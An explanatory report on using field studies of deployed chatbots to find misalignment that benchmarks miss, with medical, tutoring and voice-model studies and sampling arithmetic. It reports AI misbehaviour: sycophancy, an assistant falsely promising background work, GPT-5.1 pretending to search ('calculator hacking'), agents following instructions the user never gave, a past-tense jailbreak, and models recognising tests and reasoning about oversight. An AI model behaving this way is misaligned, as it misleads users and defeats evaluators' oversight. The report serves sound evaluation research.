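# Field studies of deployed chatbots as a way to find misalignment that benchmarks miss

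## What field studies and benchmarks each observe

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, which learn how to produce replies from a very large body of text. Before developers release a new model, they test it, mostly on questions and tasks they have prepared in advance. A field study instead examines an assistant as people use it for their own purposes. Researchers may ask users to keep a diary, interview them, watch them at work or read their stored conversations. People use assistants in ways that test designers did not foresee, and some bad behaviour appears only in those uses.

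In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot named Tay on Twitter, and within hours it was producing explicit and harmful content. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) grant that internet trolls can be blamed, but they also read the episode as a failure of testing, because the evaluation had not accounted for how users would change the model's behaviour.

### Testing before release

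The basic kind of benchmark is static. It has a fixed set of prompts (the texts given to a model to answer) and a fixed scoring rule, and it is run without a live user. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge and problem solving with four-choice questions. The tester usually gives the model each question separately, so that it has no memory of the earlier ones, and reports the share of right answers. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) points out that a fixed input with a single reference answer lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. But because the questions are fixed, they can also end up in the text used to train later models.

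Many prompts have no single right answer, so the replies have to be graded, often by an LLM judge, a language model that the tester has told to label or score another model's output. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automatic grading, often of this kind, as increasingly central to how organisations compare models, because it can handle large volumes and applies the same evaluation to every model. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) treats the reliability of LLM judges as an open question.

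In adversarial testing, or red teaming, experts try to make a model misbehave and record how they did it. The method can be very simple. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that ChatGPT models went through at that time. The company ran benchmarks on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and its own experts talked to each new model in what they called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm that malicious users might do. The most advanced models also went through red teaming. Finally, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of real users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the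 old one. These people used the model for their own purposes before its full release, but an A/B test yields aggregate figures, and a thumbs-up is not evidence that a reply was true or helped the person.

### What shows up in use

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) gives a small example from ChatGPT's records. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete whole rows or only some cells. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking first or making a backup. The user ran it and came back, surprised and annoyed, to report that the data was gone.

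The code may have looked fine, and the mistake became visible because somebody ran it on a real spreadsheet and then complained. A benchmark would have caught it only if it included that ambiguous request, or one like it, and a scoring rule written to check for lost rows. A field study starts with the request in the person's own words, the exchanges that led up to it, and sometimes what the person did next.

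The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in ARIA, its programme for testing AI applications. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing confirms the capabilities a developer claims, red teaming attempts to induce risks, and field testing examines the good and bad effects of regular use. NIST hopes to learn from field testing what content people were exposed to, how often interactions were helpful or harmful, and for whom. NIST (2025) reported a pilot that combined all three levels.

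Some tests described as "field" work fall outside the definition of a field study given above. NIST places its field testers in "pseudo-real world conditions". Wang and colleagues recruited 800 users of ChatGPT and Gemini for what they call a field evaluation, but the researchers wrote or chose the prompts, and the participants pasted them into their own accounts. Such designs keep some real-life conditions, such as the account history in Wang and colleagues' study, but participants don't use the chatbot for their own purposes.

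Field studies offer less control than benchmarks. Researchers cannot rerun the same month of conversations on next year's model, and they can record a failure only after someone has encountered it. Rare failures may not appear at all. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably be absent from a sample of one million. They want to keep traditional tests for such cases.

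### Misalignment, and other things that go wrong

Only some failures in use are misalignment, meaning model behaviour that works against what the user or developer intends or would endorse on reflection. An assistant that misreads a blurred photograph of a recipe lacks an ability, which is a different problem. If an app drops the last ten pages of a contract without warning and the model summarises the pages it received, the interface design is at fault. If a person pastes in last year's contract by mistake and gets an accurate summary of it, the failure is a user error.

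In one case that Sheahan reports, ChatGPT repeatedly promised a user that it would do a piece of work in the background, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours before the assistant admitted that it could not do the work. The misalignment was in the promises, which kept the user waiting for hours when the missing ability alone would have wasted only a minute. Sheahan also excludes misuse by people. In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message that asked someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. If the user were to mislead someone with it, OpenAI would count that as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the model.

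*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on the early code-writing model Codex, draws the distinction more formally. It counts a model as misaligned with the user's intent if the model outputs B where the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can tell which situations call for A and which for B. Capability must be shown separately, and it is enough that someone can get the model to do the task by rewording the prompt or by a small amount of further training that draws on abilities the model already has.

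A more capable model does not necessarily keep more closely to what the user asked. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. While working, the agents came across both useful hints and instructions that the user had never given. GPT-5.5 was the most capable at the tasks but scored comparatively low on keeping to the user's request, while Claude Opus 4.7's scores on the two measures were much closer together. In one task, recovering lost database records, three agents all used the hint, but only Claude Opus 4.7 ignored the instruction that hadn't come from the user.

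*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) raises an objection that applies strongly to field studies, which so often start from a bad outcome. Nobody can observe an intention, and the word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the user would have endorsed. With hindsight, a researcher can nearly always find one of these that the model went against, so "misalignment" comes to mean failure in general. The objection is fair, and the part of this report's definition most vulnerable to it is the phrase "would endorse on reflection".

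Researchers usually write down the standard they will apply before looking at the data. Those who label conversations use a codebook of definitions and examples to decide what counts. Sheahan compared her cases with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. A failure mode is a recurring type of bad behaviour that researchers can describe, recognise and count using such a standard. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The prevalence of a failure mode is the share of conversations, messages or users affected, and these shares can differ widely for the same data.

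### The main kinds of field study

In a diary study, participants record their uses of an assistant and their reactions over days or weeks. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), people who turned to AI for emotional support did this for two weeks, filling in a 12-question form soon after each such conversation. They could also attach the transcript. *More than Decision Support* (2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks and collected 587 entries about their health questions.

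Diary studies usually include interviews, as both of these did, so that the researcher can ask what an entry meant. Ethnography is long, close observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews. An observer can notice habits that people would not think to write down.

Other researchers work from conversation logs, the stored text of exchanges between a user and an assistant. In data donation, users export their own history and agree to share it with researchers. Some collections are public, such as WildChat, which contains anonymised transcripts from people who were offered free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 if they agreed to the transcripts' collection and release.

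Chatbot developers hold by far the most conversation data. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users whose settings allowed it. LLM judges labelled the conversations because there were too many to read by hand. Outside researchers rarely get such access, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this as an obstacle to independent study of how chatbots affect users.

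### How a benchmark can miss a failure

When a failure turns up in use after a model has passed its tests, there are three possible explanations.

A benchmark can test only for failures that somebody has already imagined or seen. With GPT-5.1, ChatGPT began using its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. This was a new kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI had not been tracking, so there may have been no test for it.

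In other cases, a test existed but gave a misleading rate. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe replies to its prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in actual ChatGPT traffic fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. Because the prompts are deliberately hard, the score shows that the model can still fail but doesn't predict how often it will fail in ordinary use.

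The remaining possibility is that a test or a warning existed, and the developer did not run the test or did not heed the warning. OpenAI released the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which proved markedly sycophantic, although some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. (The release process also had no specific test for sycophancy, so more than one explanation can hold for the same failure.)

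It matters which of the three applies to each case in the later sections, because the remedies have little in common. Field studies are most clearly useful for finding failures that nobody has imagined. Correcting a misleading rate requires prompts that resemble real traffic. If people ignored a warning, the evidence was already available, and the company needs to change how it decides on a release.

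### Why tests and use can differ

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* speaks of an "evaluation gap" between results before release and behaviour in the world. Several quite different things can open it:

- Coverage is narrow. A set of tests holds the uses that its designers thought of. In 2023 Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *The Shifted and The Overlooked*, found that the benchmarks of the day largely neglected design and planning, both common among real requests.
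- The prompts are unrepresentative, because testers write them by hand or pick them for their difficulty.
- There is no live user to misunderstand a reply, argue with it or act on it.
- Conversations are short, often a single question. A test of that length cannot show what develops over many turns, as *StabilityBench* (2026) notes.
- Memory and personal settings are missing. ChatGPT can store facts about its user and Gemini can draw on the user's search history, whereas the tested model usually starts blank.
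- The model may recognise that it is in a test, which may change how it behaves. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

Test designers can fix some of this before a model is released. *StabilityBench* turns single-question benchmarks into longer conversations with simulated users. Williams and colleagues use deployment simulation, which starts from conversation prefixes, or real conversations cut off after a chosen user message. They give many of these prefixes to an unreleased model and label its replies. The prompts are then as varied as real traffic, some include a long history, and little in them looks like a test. However, the method produces only one new reply to each prefix and no user receives it, so researchers can't observe whether someone would believe the reply, run its code or come back the next day.

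## Where test results and behaviour with real users come apart

A model can do well on a test and still be of little use to the person consulting it. Several research teams have measured this gap by comparing a model's test results with what happens when people use it. The gap is widest in medicine, where the outcome depends on what people tell the assistant and how they interpret its answer.

### A medical trial with members of the public

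*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten case descriptions, ranging from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

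The team, led from the University of Oxford, then recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them up to two cases to act out. Participants had to choose a course of action and name the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service website.

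When the researchers gave the models the full case description and the same two questions, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and picked the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group picked the right action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

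In conversations with users, the models mentioned a relevant condition in between 65.7% (GPT-4o) and 73.2% (Command R+) of cases. So in about a quarter of cases, the model could have named a relevant condition but didn't. In at least another third, the model named one but the user left it out of the final answer. Some of the models' omissions may be harmless, because a user who asks only whether to see a doctor can get good advice that names no condition.

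Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts closely, one for each pairing of model and case. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in 7 of those 16 the user mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct answer but added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a minor detail, such as the words "Saudi Arabia". Elsewhere in the data, two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care. The 30 transcripts show what kinds of mistakes occur, but they are too few to show how common each kind is.

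Users also had trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were shorter, averaging 1.33 conditions, but only slightly more accurate, at 38.7%. When asked to justify their choices, some users said the AI had seemed confident.

The team also checked whether two cheaper kinds of test would have predicted these results. One used 236 questions about the conditions in their cases, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same case. Several times, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the case right.

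For the other test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to play a patient with no medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations, far more often than real people did. They also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people were no better at naming conditions in the cases where simulated patients did well.

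Participants in the trial acted out someone else's illness for £2.25, so it is not a field study in the sense used here. They did not have the pain or worry that might make a person describe symptoms more carefully, or less. Most of the failures the trial found are also not misalignment, since a model cannot take into account a symptom that the user never mentions. The team collected its data between August and October 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but they were unsure whether people using them would do better too.

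### Later medical studies

A Google study partly answers the question, using a somewhat newer model and real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) put a Gemini-based assistant into the Fitbit health app between June 2025 and April 2026, and 13,917 people described their own symptoms to it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the assistant, which had different instructions. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information by asking either a doctor's standard questions or questions of their own.

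The researchers counted the assistant as right if its five most likely diagnoses included the one the participant reported getting from a clinician. By that measure, the versions that interviewed the user were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. This fits the Oxford finding that people leave things out when nobody asks. Changing the instructions was enough to improve accuracy, which also suggests that the user-led version did not simply lack the ability to make the right diagnosis.

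However, Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list of diagnoses, not what participants concluded from it, so their results don't show whether people have become better at recognising a correct suggestion. The Oxford participants lost the most accuracy at that step. The accuracy figures are also based only on the 1,228 people who reported a diagnosis.

Users with some medical knowledge may do better, but the evidence is mixed. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with access to a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. In the pilot trial *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, free access to a model did not make teams faster or more accurate in simulated emergencies. Observers suspected that the students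 wrote poor prompts and relied on the model too much.

### The same prompt in a bare interface and in a personal account

Answers can also change when users don't choose the wording. Wang and colleagues compared the answers that 800 participants received to 13 prompts in their own accounts with the answers that the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave to those prompts directly through the API.

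Nine of the prompts each asked for five recommendations, such as films, restaurants or companies. On all nine, the answers from personal accounts varied more than those from the bare interface. When asked about companies, the models recommended Tesla in 93% of answers and Patagonia in 91% through the bare interface, compared with 35% and 37% in personal accounts.

Varied recommendations are acceptable and may be what users want, but variation matters more when a question has a right answer. Two of the prompts were medical questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and on one of them the answers given to the personal accounts included all four choices. But Wang and colleagues deliberately picked benchmark questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so the effect would probably be smaller on a typical question.

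Running a whole benchmark through people's accounts would have cost too much, so the team imitated ten users by adding past conversations or a personal profile to 514 MMLU questions. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, every score with this added material was lower than any score without it. Scores varied across the imitated users by about 3.7 percentage points, the gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. Differences of that size matter little to someone asking a single question, but they are large enough to change which model ranks first.

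The comparison doesn't establish the cause, because a chatbot app may differ from the bare interface in more than its memory of the user, for instance in the company's standing instructions to the model. None of the 13 prompts tested for misbehaviour such as flattery or deception, so the results show that a test can misrepresent the answers people receive, but not that personal accounts bring out more misalignment.

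### Tutors whose students do not follow

A good tutor often guides a student towards a solution with hints and questions instead of giving the answer. Teachers call this scaffolding, and tutoring benchmarks reward chatbots for it. In *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined whether students go along with it, using more than 9,000 chats from nine collections. Four collections were benchmarks, in which the tutor opens with a prepared question and the student, often played by a language model, works through to the solution. The other five came from chatbots that real students used to study.

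GPT-5-mini scored every turn on two scales. One, from 1 to 5, measured how much guidance the tutor gave. The other, from −1 (the student steers) to +1 (the student follows), measured uptake, or how far the student followed the tutor's lead. The table gives the range of average scores within each group.

| Source of the chats | Guidance by the tutor | Uptake by the student |
|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks | 3.02 to 3.97 | 0.59 to 0.80 |
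| Three chatbots in real use, instructed to guide | 2.43 to 4.05 | 0.30 to 0.68 |
| Two chatbots in real use, without that instruction | 1.41 to 1.67 | −0.07 to −0.02 |

The score of 0.68 comes from a Khan Academy tutor whose published chats are a selection of good examples. The other two chatbots instructed to guide users scored 0.36 and 0.30. In one chat, the tutor keeps offering hints until the student flatly demands the answer, and then gives it. A benchmark in which the student always cooperates cannot test how a tutor responds to that demand.

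The uptake scores are rough. Two people who reviewed 282 of the chats agreed with 78.9% of the judge's scores, and only moderately with each other. The students in the chats from real use are also older, mostly at university, while the benchmarks concern school pupils. In one benchmark, which recorded real pupils with human tutors, average uptake was 0.76, so real students do follow guidance in some settings. Neagu and colleagues think that students ignore a chatbot's questions more readily because they don't risk seeming rude or incapable. That is plausible, but this comparison cannot confirm it, because the students' age and the type of tutor both differ.

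Neagu and colleagues stress that low uptake isn't necessarily bad for learning. A student who has been stuck for hours may need a straight answer, and their measure does not record what anyone learned. The case also complicates the definition of misalignment, because the student may want the tutor to give the answer when the developer wants it to keep asking questions.

### Whether a model can tell a test from real use

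Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by showing complete records of the model's work to a separate copy of it and asking whether each record came from a test or from ordinary use. The records covered mathematics problems, coding tasks and alignment tests, which put a model in situations where it might cheat or scheme.

The copy labelled 98.9 to 100% of the records from each kind of test as tests, along with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its reasoning referred mostly to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mislabelled seemed to come largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

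These rates show that the tests are easy to tell apart from real use. They do not show that GPT-5.2 noticed the difference while it was working, because the copy was given the finished record and asked a direct question. Williams and colleagues therefore also used another language model as a monitor to read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it replies. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an evaluation in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in the two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. The monitor found no such remarks in the tests of ability.

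A broader measure, which the researchers call metagaming, counts any reasoning about how others will check or oversee the work. Such reasoning appeared in 62 to 76% of samples from the alignment tests and in 0.12% of real conversations. All of these figures depend on what the model writes down, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

It is harder to say how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The monitors judged that thoughts about being tested influenced the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed real conversations, but this is one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Running the same task with and without the features that reveal it as a test, and counting the misbehaviour in each version, would give stronger evidence. Without that comparison, it is uncertain even whether tests understate or overstate misbehaviour.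 A model might behave better because it suspects that someone is watching, or worse because it concludes that nothing real is at stake.

Whether a model recognises that it is being tested probably matters little for some tests. A model that recognises a maths competition problem has no obvious reason to do anything except solve it. Recognition mainly casts doubt on the results of honesty and obedience tests, which are also the tests in which GPT-5.2 most often wrote about being tested. Deployment simulation reduces this problem by starting from real conversations, and all three measures stayed within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

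### A benchmark that tracked user satisfaction

Benchmark results sometimes agree with users' ratings. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) tested 18 speech models on about 16,000 items from five benchmarks. They also recruited people in the United States to hold ten-minute conversations with seven of the models and rate their satisfaction. Most participants had a set goal, such as booking a flight, while a fifth of them could talk about anything.

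Across 776 conversations, the correlation between a model's benchmark score and its average satisfaction rating was 0.851, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 would mean that satisfaction rose exactly in step with the score. The benchmark therefore gives developers useful evidence about which of several voice models people will prefer, and running it is much cheaper than recruiting hundreds of people for every new model.

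The correlation is less certain than the number of conversations suggests, because it is based on only seven models. The usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.98, and leaving out the weakest model lowers the correlation to roughly 0.72. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni had the same benchmark score but received quite different ratings, 4.98 and 4.21 out of 6.

Gan and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict satisfaction from 100 selected benchmark items, and it reached a correlation of 0.978. Their procedure inflates that number, as they acknowledge, because each time they checked the predictions, they had already used the ratings of six of the seven models for training.

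The written comments help explain what the benchmarks left out. Dissatisfied users complained most often about robotic speech, which made up 42.8% of complaints, while poor speech recognition made up only 8.7%. Satisfaction ratings also miss some problems. People rated the assistant straight after talking to it, so they could not report a mistake they discovered the next day, and a flattering assistant might have pleased them.

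The findings of the voice study and the Oxford trial are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gan and colleagues compared models with one another, and a benchmark can rank models roughly correctly without predicting how well people will do with any of them. In the Oxford trial, all three models named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases when tested alone, but most users of each model failed to name one.

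## Choosing a kind of study: what each can detect and what it costs

A researcher looking for failures that nobody has listed needs either many conversation logs or a group of users who will report whatever goes wrong. Logs cover far more conversations, but diaries and interviews can reveal failures that leave no trace in the text, such as advice that looked sound but turned out badly a week later. Diaries, interviews and observation are also the best way to learn what a failure meant to the user, because logs don't record what happens after the conversation.

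To estimate how common a known failure is, researchers need a random sample and a codebook fixed in advance. A diary study with 25 participants can't produce that estimate, even if they write careful entries.

To compare models fairly, researchers must give each the same input. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, gave 10,000 prompts from the public WildChat collection to 15 models from four companies and had an LLM judge look for misaligned replies. Ordinary traffic supports weaker comparisons, because both the users' requests and the company's instructions to the model change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. The patient diary study, *More than Decision Support*, could not have ranked models either, because participants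 chose their own apps and three people used eight each. Finding out which model helps people most requires a randomised trial like the Oxford one.

In the table, a study's "reach" is the lowest prevalence at which it has a 95% chance of encountering a behavior at least once, unless otherwise noted.

| Question | Suitable study | Reach | Main cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which failures has nobody listed? | Open-ended audit of logs | 0.003% of conversations, with 100,000 | Machine reading and human checks | Short, once the logs are in hand |
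| What does a failure mean to people? | Diaries and interviews | 11% of people, with 25 | Staff time; payments of about $1,130 | Four weeks of entries, plus recruitment and analysis |
| How common is a known failure? | Random sample of logs, fixed codebook | A rate of 0.1% to within a fifth, with 100,000 | Labelling and human checks | Short, once the logs are in hand |
| Which model misbehaves less? | Same prompts for every model | 0.03% of replies, with 10,000 per model | Model use and labelling | Short |
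| Which model helps people more? | Randomised trial | A gap of about 8 percentage points, with 600 answers per group | £3,000 to £4,000 for 1,300 people, plus experts | About eight weeks of data collection in the Oxford trial |

### The chance of seeing a failure at least once

Suppose that a failure occurs in a share *p* of cases and that a researcher examines *n* independent cases. Any one case is free of the failure with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore

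1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, *n* has to be ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The numerator is about −3 and, for small *p*, the denominator is about −*p*, so about 3/*p* cases are enough. For a failure that occurs in one conversation in a thousand, that is about 3,000 conversations.

With 100,000 conversations, the rule gives a reach of 3/100,000, or 0.003%, the figure that Sheahan and Carroll quote for their WildChat sample. With 25 diary keepers, the rule gives 12% and the exact formula 11.3%, so the study will probably encounter a problem that affects one person in nine, but has only about a 40% chance of including anyone affected by a problem that occurs in one person in fifty. A sample of one million conversations has only a 9.5% chance of containing an event that happens once in ten million. Raising that chance to 95% would take 30 million conversations.

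The same arithmetic helps interpret a study that finds nothing. If a failure doesn't appear in *n* cases, its prevalence is unlikely to exceed about 3/*n*. Before examining GPT-5.4's real traffic, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur at a rate of roughly 0.003% or more, and their automated audit found none.

That result assumes that researchers recognise every failure in the conversations they audit. If they recognise half, they need twice as many conversations. Williams and colleagues had one known case to check their method against, the calculator hacking of GPT-5.1, and it was a fairly common failure. Some methods are unsuited to finding rare failures, whatever the sample size. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe an Anthropic system that summarises conversations and groups similar ones. They warn that it cannot pick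 out a single case of extreme misuse, because it shows only patterns that recur across many conversations.

Measuring how often a failure happens takes many more cases than showing that it happens at all. If a researcher finds three failures in 100,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0006% to 0.009%, a fourteenfold range. If the researcher finds 100, the estimate is 0.1% and the interval extends about a fifth of that in either direction.

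Researchers can try to forecast the risk of failures that are too rare to detect with any affordable sample. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a model's replies to the same request vary. A request that gets a safe reply on one try might get a harmful reply once in a thousand tries. If *n* requests have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), which reduces to the formula above when the probabilities are all equal.

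Jones and colleagues measured these probabilities for a small set of requests, fitted a line to the ten highest on a suitable scale, and extended it to much larger numbers of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. The method depends on later requests resembling the tested ones, and the researcher has to name the behaviour beforehand. Researchers can therefore use it to estimate how the risk of a failure found in a field study will grow with use, but not to discover new failures. Williams and colleagues suggest that later work oversample the conversations where trouble is likely and then correct the estimated rate for the oversampling.

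### Why a thousand messages from one person are not a thousand cases

The formula requires cases to be independent, but messages from the same user are not. They share that person's habits, subjects and account history, and many come from the same conversation. Once an assistant has gone wrong in a long conversation, its next reply is more likely to go wrong too.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. One person's log supplied 121,415 of the messages, or 31%. If every message were independent, the collection would be large enough to reliably detect a problem that occurs in 0.0008% of messages. Counted by person, it can reliably detect only a problem that affects at least about 15% of people like these 19.

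The useful number usually lies somewhere between the count of people and the count of messages, and survey statisticians have a formula for it. If each person contributes *m* messages, and two messages from the same person have a correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), then *n* messages are worth

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However large *m* becomes, this never exceeds the number of people divided by ρ. With 19 people and an assumed correlation of only 0.05, the limit is 380, so nearly 400,000 messages would carry about as much information on prevalence as 380 messages from 380 strangers. The uneven contributions make matters worse. In their analysis of how long conversations last, Moore and colleagues calculated the margins of error by participant for this reason.

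Diary entries have the same limitation. The 25 patients wrote between 8 and 28 entries each. Another month of writing would have shown more about how each of them used an assistant, but would have done little to reveal problems that none of them had. A researcher with money for more data should therefore usually recruit more people to detect problems, and follow the same people for longer to understand how a problem develops.

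### What the work costs

Participants in the patient diary study earned $1.50 for each valid entry and $10 for completing the study and its interview. For 587 entries and 25 people, that comes to about $1,130, an average of about $45 a person.

Staff time costs much more. To end up with 25 usable participants, the researchers enrolled 42, of whom seven dropped out and ten wrote entries too brief or irrelevant to use. One researcher monitored submissions for four weeks and contacted anyone who missed more than three days in a row. The interviews lasted 30 to 90 minutes each, which makes between 12 and 38 hours of recordings. Three researchers separately coded the first 165 entries, and two then coded the full set. If coding takes ten minutes an entry, two people need nearly 200 hours for the entries alone. At $40 an hour, that would be about $7,800, seven times the payments to participants.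 (The ten minutes and the hourly rate are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if both are half as large.)

Recruiting a large panel for a single short session is cheap. Bean and colleagues paid 1,298 people £2.25 each, or about £2,920, plus about £220 to 98 people they had to replace when the models failed to respond. Rates have risen a little since then. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of chatbots that ask clarifying questions, paid participants £3 and a £0.20 bonus for a session with a median length of 17 minutes. At that rate, a panel of 1,298 people would cost about £4,150, before the recruitment platform's fee.

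*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week experiment with 981 people and more than 300,000 messages. At the diary study's average of $45 a person, participant payments for a panel that size would total about $44,000.

Using a model to label messages has made large logs affordable to study. Moore and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash Preview as their judge. At the end of November 2026, Google Cloud listed its batch price as $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or fragment of a word. The study's codebook has 28 codes, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's, and the model is prompted about one code at a time. If chatbots and users each sent half of the 391,562 messages, labelling them all takes about 5.5 million requests. Assuming 2,000 input tokens and 100 output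 tokens per request, this would cost about $3,560.

Using a single request per message to cover the whole codebook would cut the cost to about $570, assuming 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens per request, though the labels might be less accurate. A stronger judge would cost more. At Gemini 4 Argon's standard December price of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the 5.5 million separate requests would cost about $55,000, and more if the model reasons before answering, because Google charges for that text as output. By comparison, one person would need more than 3,200 hours to read every message once at 30 seconds each.

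People, including some experts, still have to check the labels. Moore and colleagues had three raters label each of 560 messages, and two researchers read all 214 messages that the judge had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. At two minutes each, those 2,108 readings would take about 70 hours. A clinician at an assumed $100 an hour would cost about $7,000, twice the machine cost. In the Oxford trial, seven doctors with an average of 24 years in practice did the expert work early on.

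Studies with participants also need approval from an ethics committee. The main burden is delay, because the team must settle its consent forms and its plans for storing data and handling risks before it recruits anyone. Outside researchers who want a company's private logs must also negotiate access with the company.

A study also needs to set aside resources for looking after its participants. The diary study followed patients with conditions as serious as thyroid cancer, and its researchers had a strict rule against intervening, so they didn't correct anything an assistant told a participant. They had warned everyone at the start that the tools don't replace professional care. Not intervening keeps the observations natural, but a team that reads entries as they arrive may learn that someone is in danger. It should decide beforehand when to make an exception to the rule and who will contact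 the person.

The people who read the logs can suffer too. One of the 19 users in Moore and colleagues' collection died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot, and other logs deal with sexual trauma and plans to kill. The research team included a psychiatrist. A project that expects such material should pay for similar expertise, counselling, and enough readers that nobody has to read the worst of it alone.

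### Results about models that users no longer have

Bean and colleagues published in February 2026, nearly 16 months after they finished collecting data. The ChatGPT traffic that Williams and colleagues analysed came from four successive models in about eight months. At a similar pace, a model could be several versions out of date by the time a journal publishes a study of it.

Studies that start from harm rely on even older chats, because people come forward only after something has gone wrong. Moore and colleagues collected logs between September 2025 and January 2026, when GPT-5 was already in use, but 81% of the chats whose model they could identify were with the older GPT-4o. In a diary study, by contrast, a company could replace the model behind an app partway through the four weeks. Participants may not notice, so researchers should record the model's name and version with each entry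 whenever the app displays that information.

Delay harms some findings more than others. A failure rate describes one model under one set of instructions, so it may be out of date within weeks. Users' habits probably change more slowly. For example, people who leave out a symptom when they describe an illness to one chatbot are likely to do the same with its successor. Companies can shorten the delay for failure rates by labelling their own traffic as it arrives.

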